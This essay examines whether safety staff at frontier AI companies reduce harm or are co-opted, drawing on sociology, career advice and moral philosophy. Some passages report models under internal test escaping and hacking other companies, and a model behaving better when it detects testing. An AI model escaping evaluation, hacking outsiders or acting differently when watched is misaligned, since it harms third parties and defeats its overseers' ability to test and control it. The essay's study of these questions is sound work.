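# When safety staff inside AI companies reduce harm and when they are co-opted

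## What safety staff do and what it means to be co-opted

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier AI companies employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the models' dangers. Some of these people took the job because they fear that AI could do enormous harm and hope to make it less dangerous from the inside. Critics say that they change little and that their presence makes the companies look more responsible than they are. Sociologists call this outcome co-optation, a term that entered the field through a study of an American government agency of the 1930s and 1940s.

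In autumn 2026, safety staff who left AI companies and those who stayed seemed to largely agree on how dangerous the technology was, but they disagreed about what a worried person achieves by working there. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed parts of the warning but stayed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In October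 David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026).

### The jobs

Coxon, whose resignation drew the most attention, worked on the pretraining team rather than in safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Most employees of these companies also work outside safety. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, judges that the vast majority of jobs there mainly help the company succeed and speed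 up progress towards more powerful systems. Its exceptions are jobs aimed directly at the dangers, and these jobs vary a good deal in what they produce.

Alignment researchers try to get models to do what people want, including in situations that nobody foresaw in training. They develop training methods and run experiments that show where those methods fail. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This made models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field, as 80,000 Hours notes. According to Marks, researchers currently have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" but no reliable way to align these systems.

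The staff who test for dangerous capabilities set a model tasks such as breaking into a computer network, to learn how much damage it could do in the wrong hands or on its own. They produce a measurement, and usually a judgement about whether the model has crossed some threshold. In 2026 the testing itself harmed outsiders. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models under internal test at the two companies escaped and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nolan reports that both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated. So the tests did yield information that the companies acted on.

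Safeguards teams build systems meant to stop people from misusing a model, such as filters on requests and answers and tools that spot suspicious accounts. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic put filters on its Claude Opus 4 model to block help with biological weapons. Security staff have the narrower task of protecting the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

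Most of the remaining work is writing documents. Safety staff write the safety report, often called a system card, that comes out with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. This was Robinson's job at OpenAI. Policy staff deal with governments and write the safety framework, in which a company commits to testing for certain dangers and taking certain steps if a model reaches a set level. Anthropic published the first such framework, its responsible scaling policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that the first influenced the other two. If that is right, a few policy staff at one company changed the frameworks of its two main rivals, though governments were asking for such policies at the same time and would probably have got some version of them anyway.

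Better security for a model's weights works whether or not anyone outside the company hears about it, but a safety report works only through its readers. Executives deciding on a release may read it and hold the model back, which reduces harm. Regulators, customers and job applicants may take the existence of a long and careful report as a sign that the company is careful, which produces trust. The same report can have either effect without the other, so co-optation is probably a greater hazard for the people who write reports and policies than for the people who guard the weights.

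### Selznick's definition

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its standard definition in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949): an organization co-opts by "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). The definition leaves open whether the newcomers get any power, and Selznick distinguished two cases. In formal co-optation, an organization that needs outsiders' approval, or their help in reaching the public, gives them seats, titles and public responsibility but keeps making the decisions itself. In informal co-optation, it shares actual power, generally without publicizing it, because the outsiders are strong enough to hurt it.

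Selznick's example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the United States government set up in 1933 to build dams, supply cheap electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency had powerful enemies and made a doctrine of working through local institutions. It handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that spoke mainly for better-off farmers. This led to informal co-optation, in which the colleges and their allies defended the agency but also changed its policies. The agency's agricultural wing sided with them against other federal bodies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil, and the agency backed away from its policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public hands. There was also formal co-optation, in which associations of local farmers helped to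 run the fertilizer programme but had little say over its content.

Historians still argue over the case. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early years, puts much more weight on New Deal conflicts and plain domination. The distinction still holds up well enough, because it does not depend on exactly why the agency developed as it did.

The everyday use of "co-opted" covers only half of Selznick's idea. When critics say that an AI company has co-opted its safety staff, they mean that it has absorbed people who might have threatened it and carried on as before, which is close to formal co-optation. In informal co-optation, the outsiders got inside the organization and more or less bent it to their own ends. A person who joins Anthropic or OpenAI to change it is, in Selznick's terms, hoping for informal co-optation. Selznick's account suggests when to expect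 it. The agricultural colleges had political support that the agency could not do without, while the farmers' associations mostly had their goodwill to offer. By analogy, a safety team can be expected to get real power if the company needs something that the team can credibly withhold, and a title without power if it does not.

The analogy is loose in one respect. The colleges kept their own budgets, members and friends in Congress after they began working with the agency. A safety researcher who takes a job at an AI company is paid by the organization they hope to restrain, which probably makes the formal outcome more likely than it was in Tennessee.

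### Decoupling

Co-optation happens to people, while decoupling is a related idea about organizational structures. Decoupling is a gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the result it claims to seek. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the first gap in 1977. They observed that organizations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, and that an organization without them looks negligent. Their examples included economic forecasts, which reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and safety departments. These structures bring legitimacy, the belief of outsiders that an organization acts acceptably, which in turn brings money and recruits.

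The adopted structure can get in the way of daily work. An organization that strictly enforced its own rules would keep producing evidence of its failures. Organizations therefore tend to keep the rules but inspect lightly, describe their goals vaguely, and let employees sort out the work among themselves. In Meyer and Rowan's account, hospitals "treat, not cure" their patients and avoid collecting figures on cure rates.

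All of this can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations of this kind run on good faith, and that the people inside them work hard behind the scenes to make things work. An outsider who meets a sincere and hard-working safety team therefore learns very little about whether the company's safety structure has any effect.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice, which is less important than the gap between means and ends. Ignoring an adopted policy is increasingly risky for a company, because demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what their policies require. They thought it was now more common for an organization to follow its policy without achieving the intended result. They expected this where the link between an activity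 and its outcome is hard to see. When organizations go on monitoring such activities anyway, they argued, internal structures grow more complicated, reform never ends, and resources shift away from the core goal.

AI companies offer possible examples of both gaps. The pauses of 2026 may show a gap between policy and practice. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their escaped models, yet Nolan also reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. This is a decoupling of policy from practice only if the pause was meant to cover such training. If it covered only the runs under investigation, OpenAI did what it said, but not what a casual reader would take "pause" to mean. A company can also close the gap by dropping a promise, which doesn't make its practice any safer. Anthropic removed a core safety commitment in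 early 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*.

The means–ends gap is easier to illustrate, because safety staff describe it themselves. If Marks is right that current methods only nudge models, a company can carry out every step of its alignment training as written and still end up with a model that breaks out of its test environment. Robinson made a similar point in the Atlantic essay, writing that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Frontier AI companies also seem to show Bromley and Powell's symptoms, since they keep adding evaluations, thresholds and revised frameworks. But a company that was learning quickly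 about a new technology would do the same, so the symptoms alone prove little.

### Telling the outcomes apart

A safety team can reduce harm and be co-opted at the same time. Suppose a safeguards team finds that a new model gives real help with making a pathogen, and builds a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The filter reduces the risk from that model's users. The company describes it in its safety report, and readers conclude that the company is careful in general, including about the security of its weights and its in-house use of unreleased models, where nothing has changed. The team's work has reduced a real danger and also given the company credit it has not earned. 80,000 Hours accepts the first of these effects, saying that people in safety roles can reduce risk even if their company is making things more dangerous overall.

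A fair test is whether the company acted differently because its safety staff were there, and whether outsiders trusted the company more than its conduct deserved.

Safety staff may reduce harm, or at least change something, without creating misplaced trust. If they change nothing but create misplaced trust, they have been fully co-opted. They may also do both, as in the pathogen case, and this may well be the most common outcome. If they do neither, the company has wasted some salaries, but nobody else needs to be concerned.

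The first question is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. To show impact, there must be a decision that the safety team changed, such as a delayed release or a costly safeguard that the company kept, and some reason to think that different people in the same jobs would not have changed it. Hard work and published findings are not enough. Testimony helps, but it is often vague. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, said that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His statement shows that one insider felt pressure, but not which decisions the team won or lost.

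Answering the second question requires knowing both what outsiders believe and how the company behaves, but the company's behaviour is mostly hidden from outsiders. The same statement can also lower one kind of trust and raise another. When Hubinger says in public that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, a listener has reason to trust the company's technology less and its candour more. Whether the company gets undeserved credit overall depends on what the listener does next. A regulator might press for stricter rules, or might decide that people this honest can regulate themselves.

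The means–ends gap also limits what we can learn from the first question. A company may act differently because of its safety staff and still be no safer, if the measures they won do not work. Research on corporate responsibility has the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to move on from whether companies carry out their programmes to how the programmes affect the environment and society. That is hard but possible for a polluting factory, since someone can sample the river. The worst harms that AI safety staff are trying to prevent have not happened, so the evidence can mostly show only changes in conduct, and whether those changes reduce the danger remains a matter of judgement.

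## The case for taking the job and the case against

Anyone offered a job on a safety team has to guess how much good it will do. The usual argument for accepting, based on harm reduction, is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people inside the companies make the result less harmful. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm.

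### The harm-reduction case

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) defends the move but concedes most of a critic's case against the company. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarizes as getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem for us. He thinks a more prudent world would not let any company try to build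 superintelligence, and the only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else will do it otherwise.

Carlsmith still thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A company with the strongest models can study their worst behaviour and publish the results, show that a safety practice is workable, and warn governments with some authority. He thinks these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. But he is wary of assuming that the company would do such things at a heavy cost to its business. That exception is large, because he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, which would cost its business about as much as any action could. He wishes he were more confident that it would drop out.

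His case for taking the job does not depend on that verdict. He says that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organization is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can push in a different direction from the organization's, and then the job can be good even if the company is bad for the world. He names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who both do safety research at Anthropic, as people who he thinks are right to be there.

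The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on the job description, which the company controls. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. Even a stable role may matter less than it seems. Carlsmith raises the objection that this is true of his own role, because most of the danger probably comes from models that don't follow their written instructions, and better instructions wouldn't fix that. He has some sympathy for the objection but took the job.

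Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, makes a more strategic argument. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025, he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI as close to 0 out of 10. He nonetheless thinks joining the race differs from littering, which is wrong because the world would be better off if everyone who thinks like you refrained. That reasoning applies to AI only if the other racers secretly want to slow down too, and Karnofsky thinks many of them don't. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not mind them. He argues that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shares his worries kept away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly but the result would be bad on balance.

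He says such people can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, make responsible companies more attractive to recruits so that others have to improve, and use their access to powerful models to inform the world about the risks. His model for the first is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Advocates had spent years trying to convert individuals to veganism and hoping for a ban on factory farming. They got much further by asking grocers and fast-food chains for a pledge that cost the companies little. By his rough estimate, companies kept about half of the pledges, maybe more. The campaign aimed to make things better rather than good, and he thinks that really low risk from AI will also need government policy.

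The egg campaign fits the harm-reduction case less well than Karnofsky suggests. It shows that companies adopt cheap reforms quickly, but in his own telling they did so because ten outside protesters turned up and the company disliked the publicity. An insider might design such a reform, but nothing in the story suggests that an insider could have won it alone.

Karnofsky's claim about the other companies in the race is also a little dated. By October 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the UN Security Council that they were worried about losing control of AI agents and that the world needed to slow down. If they meant it, the race looks more like a coordination problem, which Karnofsky said it was not, and refusing to take part might count for more. Otherwise he was right about the companies in the race, but his description also applies to his own employer.

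The three sources on this side are also less independent than they look. Carlsmith worked for the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, and that grant-maker is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president. These ties don't refute their arguments, but their agreement shouldn't count as three separate opinions.

### The case against

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed an open letter to AI researchers on October 8, 2026, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety efforts at the companies "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", partly because they can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. Jacob Coxon took a similar view when he resigned from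 Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

Much of Bengio's letter is about his own past. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and could not face the thought that it might do harm. He told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. His account shows how a clever person can reason badly for a long time, but it is not evidence about what safety teams achieve. Anyone with a stake in the answer is open to the same mistake, including Bengio, who runs a nonprofit that wants to hire the people he is urging to leave.

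Remmelt Ellen goes further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), where he argues that even the safety researchers do harm on average. One of his reasons is that other engineers make the models more complex, and connect them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone can invent general methods for containing what the models do. If this is true, it counts against most technical safety research anywhere, and gives a researcher no reason to prefer a nonprofit. His other reasons are specific to the companies: safety research helps them build better products, managers under competitive pressure can reassign the researchers, and the work makes the company look good.

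A harsher critic would say that the companies tend to select for safety work that permits further scaling or provides an excuse for it. Work that pointed towards stopping would get little support inside them. On this view, all the companies' safety plans are poor, so whether a company would notice its plan failing and stop matters far more than which plan is best. Carlsmith doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice and stop, so the two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

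### Speeding up the technology

80,000 Hours calls speeding up AI development the main reason not to work at these companies, because it leaves everyone less time to prepare. Safety work can also speed up development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. Ellen adds that tools for inspecting a model help engineers turn it into a product, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities.

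The usual reply is that safety roles accelerate AI progress less than other roles and often reduce risk by more. 80,000 Hours guesses that this is true of a lot of alignment research, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research has helped. It probably varies by job. Protecting a model's weights from theft adds very little to the next model's abilities, while making a model follow instructions more reliably adds a good deal, and the company would pay for that work even if nobody there cared about safety.

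Some people argue that acceleration does less harm than it seems to. The supply of computing power grows every year, so pausing research now could lead to a sudden jump later, when researchers apply their ideas to far more hardware. A steadier approach would give society more time with models that resemble the dangerous ones. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but notes that OpenAI has used the argument and undermined it by pursuing large ventures in computing hardware. Ellen asks how computing power could grow independently of AI companies when their own orders drive chip production. That seems to be a strong objection, because hardware would keep improving without AI companies, but surely more slowly.

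Another reply is that one more person makes no noticeable difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours counted around 6,000 authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000. But most of those authors never worked on a frontier model, and the group that builds one is much smaller, so this fraction understates one person's share of the work. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument, because people can use it to justify almost anything.

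### Leaving outside work undone

Anyone who joins an AI company gives up the work they would have done elsewhere, and they give up more now that the alternatives have improved. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, think tanks and university groups. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, but says it lacks time and people.

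Outsiders can also do some things better. Benton doubts that politicians will restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing, and he left partly to show that independent checks are possible. An evaluator on a company's payroll can't easily tell the public that the company was wrong to release a model.

One argument for taking the job is that some safety work needs the company's models and computers, and that results from inside reach the models faster. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a post by a researcher who was about to join such a team, explains that an outside idea helps only if someone who works on the model reads about it, thinks it is good enough to change their plans, and then uses it. Inside the company, a manager is responsible for getting the idea to the right people. This advantage matters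 more when less time remains before dangerous systems arrive.

The same post gives an example against taking the job. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, which the companies later adopted. AI control is a set of methods for safely getting useful work out of a model even if it can't be trusted. According to the post, most promising research programmes in AI safety began outside the companies, where people have more freedom to pursue odd ideas. So an inventive researcher may give up more by joining a company than a good engineer would who wants to improve an existing method.

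80,000 Hours stresses the skills, contacts and credentials that a frontier company gives people early in their careers. But the hiring bar is so high that anyone who clears it can probably already do good research elsewhere, and the credential is most useful to people who plan to leave.

Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic has absorbed too much of the field's talent, which can lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize the company. He is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. He also says that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should consider what its staff would be doing instead. This is much harder than the usual comparison, in which Anthropic disappears and its rivals carry on, and it makes the company look less good.

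### Lending a good name

Ellen argues that a serious-looking safety effort helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. In a comment on his post, a representative of 80,000 Hours defended recommending these jobs, writing that working at the companies can be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Another reader then asked whether such recommendations also lend the companies the good reputation of 80,000 Hours. The current version of the 80,000 Hours career review is more cautious. It recommends avoiding roles outside safety unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

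Carlsmith worries that his own move will lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, so he published a long account of what he does and doesn't endorse. He also agreed with the company in advance that he could write freely about AI and would need its approval only for writing about his work there. This is about as much as one person can do, and it probably works for people who read the post. But a job applicant or a legislator will more likely know only that a respected person who worries about AI now works at Anthropic, and few safety staff publish anything similar. The post by the incoming safety researcher adds that employees may not notice when the company starts using their work for publicity, and can do little about it if they do.

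### The choice as a sum

These considerations fit into a simple sum. Let D be the direct safety gain from the person's work and I the good that comes from their influence on the company's other decisions. Against these stand A, the harm from acceleration, L, the harm from the legitimacy that the person lends the company, and O, the value of the outside work they forgo. The value V of taking the job is then:

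V = D + I − A − L − O

In an invented example with arbitrary units, D = 3, I = 1, A = 1.5, L = 1 and O = 1. The benefits (D + I) total 4 and the downsides (A + L + O) total 3.5, so V = +0.5 and the person should take the job. I is smaller than D because 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture or decisions, and treats any such influence as a bonus.

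This calculation assumes the job would otherwise go unfilled. In practice the company would hire someone else, so the comparison should be with what that person would have done. Suppose the replacement would have supplied 70 percent of each of the four inside terms, D, I, A and L. Those terms add up to 1.5, and only 30 percent of that is due to the person who takes the job, so the result is 0.3 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.55.

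The net value turns negative because the discount applies only to what happens inside the company. The replacement would have done most of the safety work and most of the damage, but none of the newcomer's outside work, so O stays at its full value. With these numbers, the job stops being worthwhile once a replacement would supply more than a third of the inside terms.

A replacement might match the newcomer more closely on some of the four terms than on others, which can change the answer again. A competent engineer with no particular fear of AI might accelerate progress as much as a worried one and make the company look almost as careful, but do less useful safety work and rarely object to anything. A famous critic of the industry, however, lends it credibility that an unknown hire could not. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of each term is due to the newcomer in each case.

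| What the replacement would have supplied | D | I | A | L | O | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an empty chair) | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 70% of every inside term | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.55 |
| 50% of D, 20% of I, 90% of A and L | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −1 | +1.05 |
| 70% of D, I and A, but 10% of L | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.15 |

The harm-reduction case relies on something like the third row. Karnofsky expects others to fill the gap if worried people leave, which makes A largely replaceable. The job is then worth taking only if D and I are much less replaceable, which may be true but needs to be justified. People who excuse the acceleration by saying "they would build it without me" should also ask whether the company would have done the safety work without them. If a replacement would have contributed just as much to both, the job is worth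 −O.

It is hard to say how replaceable safety staff are. The incoming safety researcher reports that many more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, and is unsure how much worse the next candidate would be. 80,000 Hours says that the roles can be very hard to fill, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a real shortage of talent. An offer is also some evidence that the company expects the person to do better than the runner-up. Both accounts could be right if there are many applicants but skill drops off quickly after the top few. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to carry much weight. But the answer in the example depends on it, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that the job would otherwise go unfilled.

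The calculation also depends on what the person who doesn't get the job does instead. If they take up outside work that is 70 percent as good as the newcomer's would have been, the net loss outside is only 0.3. The total becomes 0.45 − 0.3 = +0.15, and the job is once again worth taking. If they join a rival's product team instead, this correction disappears or turns negative. The total can therefore change sign twice without any change in the job itself. The calculation is useful for finding which assumption a person's decision rests on, but the total is unreliable. If each of the original five numbers could be off by 1 in either direction, V could lie anywhere between −4.5 and +5.5.

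The sum also covers only one person's decision. When a reader told Ellen that somebody less careful would take the job, he answered that an individual calculation misses what a community could do by refusing. He argued that if advisers stopped recommending these jobs and said plainly why, the public would learn something and the companies would lose an important source of respectable recruits. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. Legitimacy may well depend on collective decisions in this way. Once a company employs a hundred credible safety researchers, one more adds almost nothing to its reputation, so each can truthfully say that their own L is tiny, even though together they supply nearly all of the company's legitimacy.

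Karnofsky also considered mass withdrawal and expected little from it, but he was mainly estimating its effect on the speed of AI progress. Ellen cares more about the signal it would send to everyone else. A walkout that barely slowed research could still change how governments see the industry, or it could leave the companies to people who don't worry about the risks. Neither has much evidence about which would happen.

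### George the chemist

So far the argument has assumed that only consequences matter. 80,000 Hours doesn't quite accept this, because it sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would get done either way. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* presents to students. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical weapons and says no. The older man replies that the job and the laboratory will exist whether or not George accepts, and that the likely replacement would pursue the research with more zeal.

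Under utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, George should accept the job, according to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*. If George's work is worth −1 and the zealot's would be worth −3, George improves the outcome by 2 by accepting. His work itself does only harm, so the benefit comes entirely from keeping out the zealot, who would do more.

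Williams used the case to show what utilitarianism leaves out, not only that it can give wrong answers. In a companion example, Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that he should. He objected that the theory ignores people's special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing, and the commitments around which they build their lives. If George must treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, he is cut off from the convictions his actions are supposed to express. Williams called this an attack on his integrity, in the sense of wholeness.

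Safety staff differ from George in at least one respect. He would be developing the weapons, only more slowly than the person who would otherwise take the job. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is acting on the conviction that makes them worry about AI, so the job need not conflict with their principles. George is more like someone who dreads advanced AI and takes a job making models more powerful because a more reckless person would otherwise have it. The objection also has force for a safety researcher who believes that nobody should be building these systems at all. It can therefore apply to one person and not to another who has the same offer. Some readers will see this as a defect in the objection, while others will think it is what the objection is meant to show.

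A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, can reply that by refusing, George keeps his conscience clean but lets the zealot make weapons that will kill people. Under any plausible morality, people should set their commitments aside in an emergency, and a technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future would surely count as one. But a consequentialist can also count effects that the simple version of the story leaves out, such as the precedent a respected chemist sets by refusing, which is Ellen's point about collective refusal. Once precedents are included, the calculation no longer clearly favours taking the job.

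### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin approach a related problem from emergency medicine in war zones, where doctors may have to deal with militias to reach patients. They treat complicity as a matter of degree. A contributor's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for having helped, how much the help contributed, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

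Lepora and Goodin hold that anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it, even if they mean well and reject the wrongdoer's aims. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), separates complicity from the more serious charge of being a co-principal. Co-principals commit the wrong jointly and bear full responsibility for the outcome, whereas a complicit person makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The size of that contribution depends, among other things, on how close it was to the wrong, how often it happened, and whether it can be undone.

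All of this assumes that the company is doing something wrong. If Anthropic is good for the world, as Carlsmith tentatively believes, a defender could say that its staff have nothing to be complicit in. But Carlsmith also objects to any private company having the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. Someone who holds both views is close to saying that the company wrongs people even if the world is better off with it.

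Safety jobs differ in how much they contribute to the AI race. An executive who decides to race shares direct responsibility for it. A researcher who publishes a method for detecting deception in models contributes little and doesn't share the race's purpose, although nobody can take the method back if it turns out to help rivals build stronger systems. Someone who writes the safety report for launch after launch contributes more often and closer to release, and can make those launches easier to defend without sharing any of the company's ambition.

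According to Lepora and Goodin, contributing to a wrong can be the right choice, though still wrong in itself, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid doctor who must pay off a militia to reach the wounded may meet this condition. A safety researcher with an offer from METR or a government institute usually has another way to do good, and so has to show that the job inside an AI company would achieve something the other job could not. Access to unreleased models might meet that test, but a better salary would not.

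Calling a job complicity may matter even to a consequentialist, because it can change how people behave once they take the job. According to a review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin want people to think deliberately about their complicity before they cross a major threshold and find it hard to turn back. For safety staff, that would mean deciding before they start which conditions would make them leave. For Carlsmith, one such condition is finding that the job stops him from writing publicly as he wants to. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep savings and friends outside the company so that they are able to leave.

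## How employees without formal power change a company

80,000 Hours advises people not to take a safety job mainly for influence. This makes sense because most safety staff have no decision right, which is recognized authority to make, delay or block a decision such as a release. They have to get someone else to act. Researchers have studied how employees do this, mostly in hospitals and large corporations, and it sometimes works.

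### Getting a manager's attention

In 1993 the management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out a theory of issue selling, which means getting top managers to notice a concern and take it up. Executives can attend to only a few of the things that happen in a large organization. The theory holds that an issue becomes important only when somebody persuades the people with authority that it is.

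Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a model behaves better when its instructions hint that someone is testing it, and she has to decide whether to raise the issue. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what makes conditions favourable for raising an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture, and they took fear of negative consequences as a sign to keep quiet. Employees therefore drop many concerns before any executive hears them. An executive who hears few objections can't easily tell whether the company has few problems or employees have stopped trying to raise them.

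An employee who decides to raise a problem has to frame it, find allies and pick her moment. *Issue Selling in the Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarizes a study of these steps at a nonprofit hospital, where 42 midlevel managers gave 82 accounts of trying to draw top management's attention to an issue. The managers presented an issue with the logic of a business plan, or tied it to a goal their bosses already had. They involved peers and superiors, both formally and informally. They also prepared before speaking up, used official channels, and thought about when to persist and when to bring in others.

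The engineer might therefore repeat her experiment and then present the result as a flaw in the safety report, since the company is about to publish scores that an outside evaluator could show to be wrong. She would first show the result to someone on the product team, so that she isn't the only person concerned about it. She would raise it a month before the release, when a delay would still cause little disruption.

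This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The study drew all its accounts from one hospital, and it mainly shows what managers believe works. They were recalling their own attempts, so they may have credited their skill for decisions that would have gone their way anyway.

### When the business case changes the goal

The hospital study defined an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance. By that definition, a danger only to people outside the hospital is not an issue until somebody connects it to performance. A change agent has to make that connection to be heard, and making it can change their goal.

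In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher expects a flaw in a model to do 100 units of damage to the public, about 5 of which would come back to the company through lawsuits, lost customers and bad press. She bases her argument on the company's losses, because the person who controls the budget cares about those, and wins approval for a fix that costs 4. A much better fix would cost 20. By her argument, the company should reject it because it costs more than the company stands to lose, even though it would save the public far more than 20. If the lawyers then find a disclaimer that cuts the company's exposure from 5 to 1, her argument no longer justifies even the cheaper fix, although the danger to the public hasn't changed.

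How a team frames a problem can also change what people measure. A team worried that a model might deceive its developers may get funding by calling the problem reliability. Its managers will then want fewer customer complaints, and complaints can fall without anyone learning whether the model would deceive its developers. New members of the team may never hear about the original worry.

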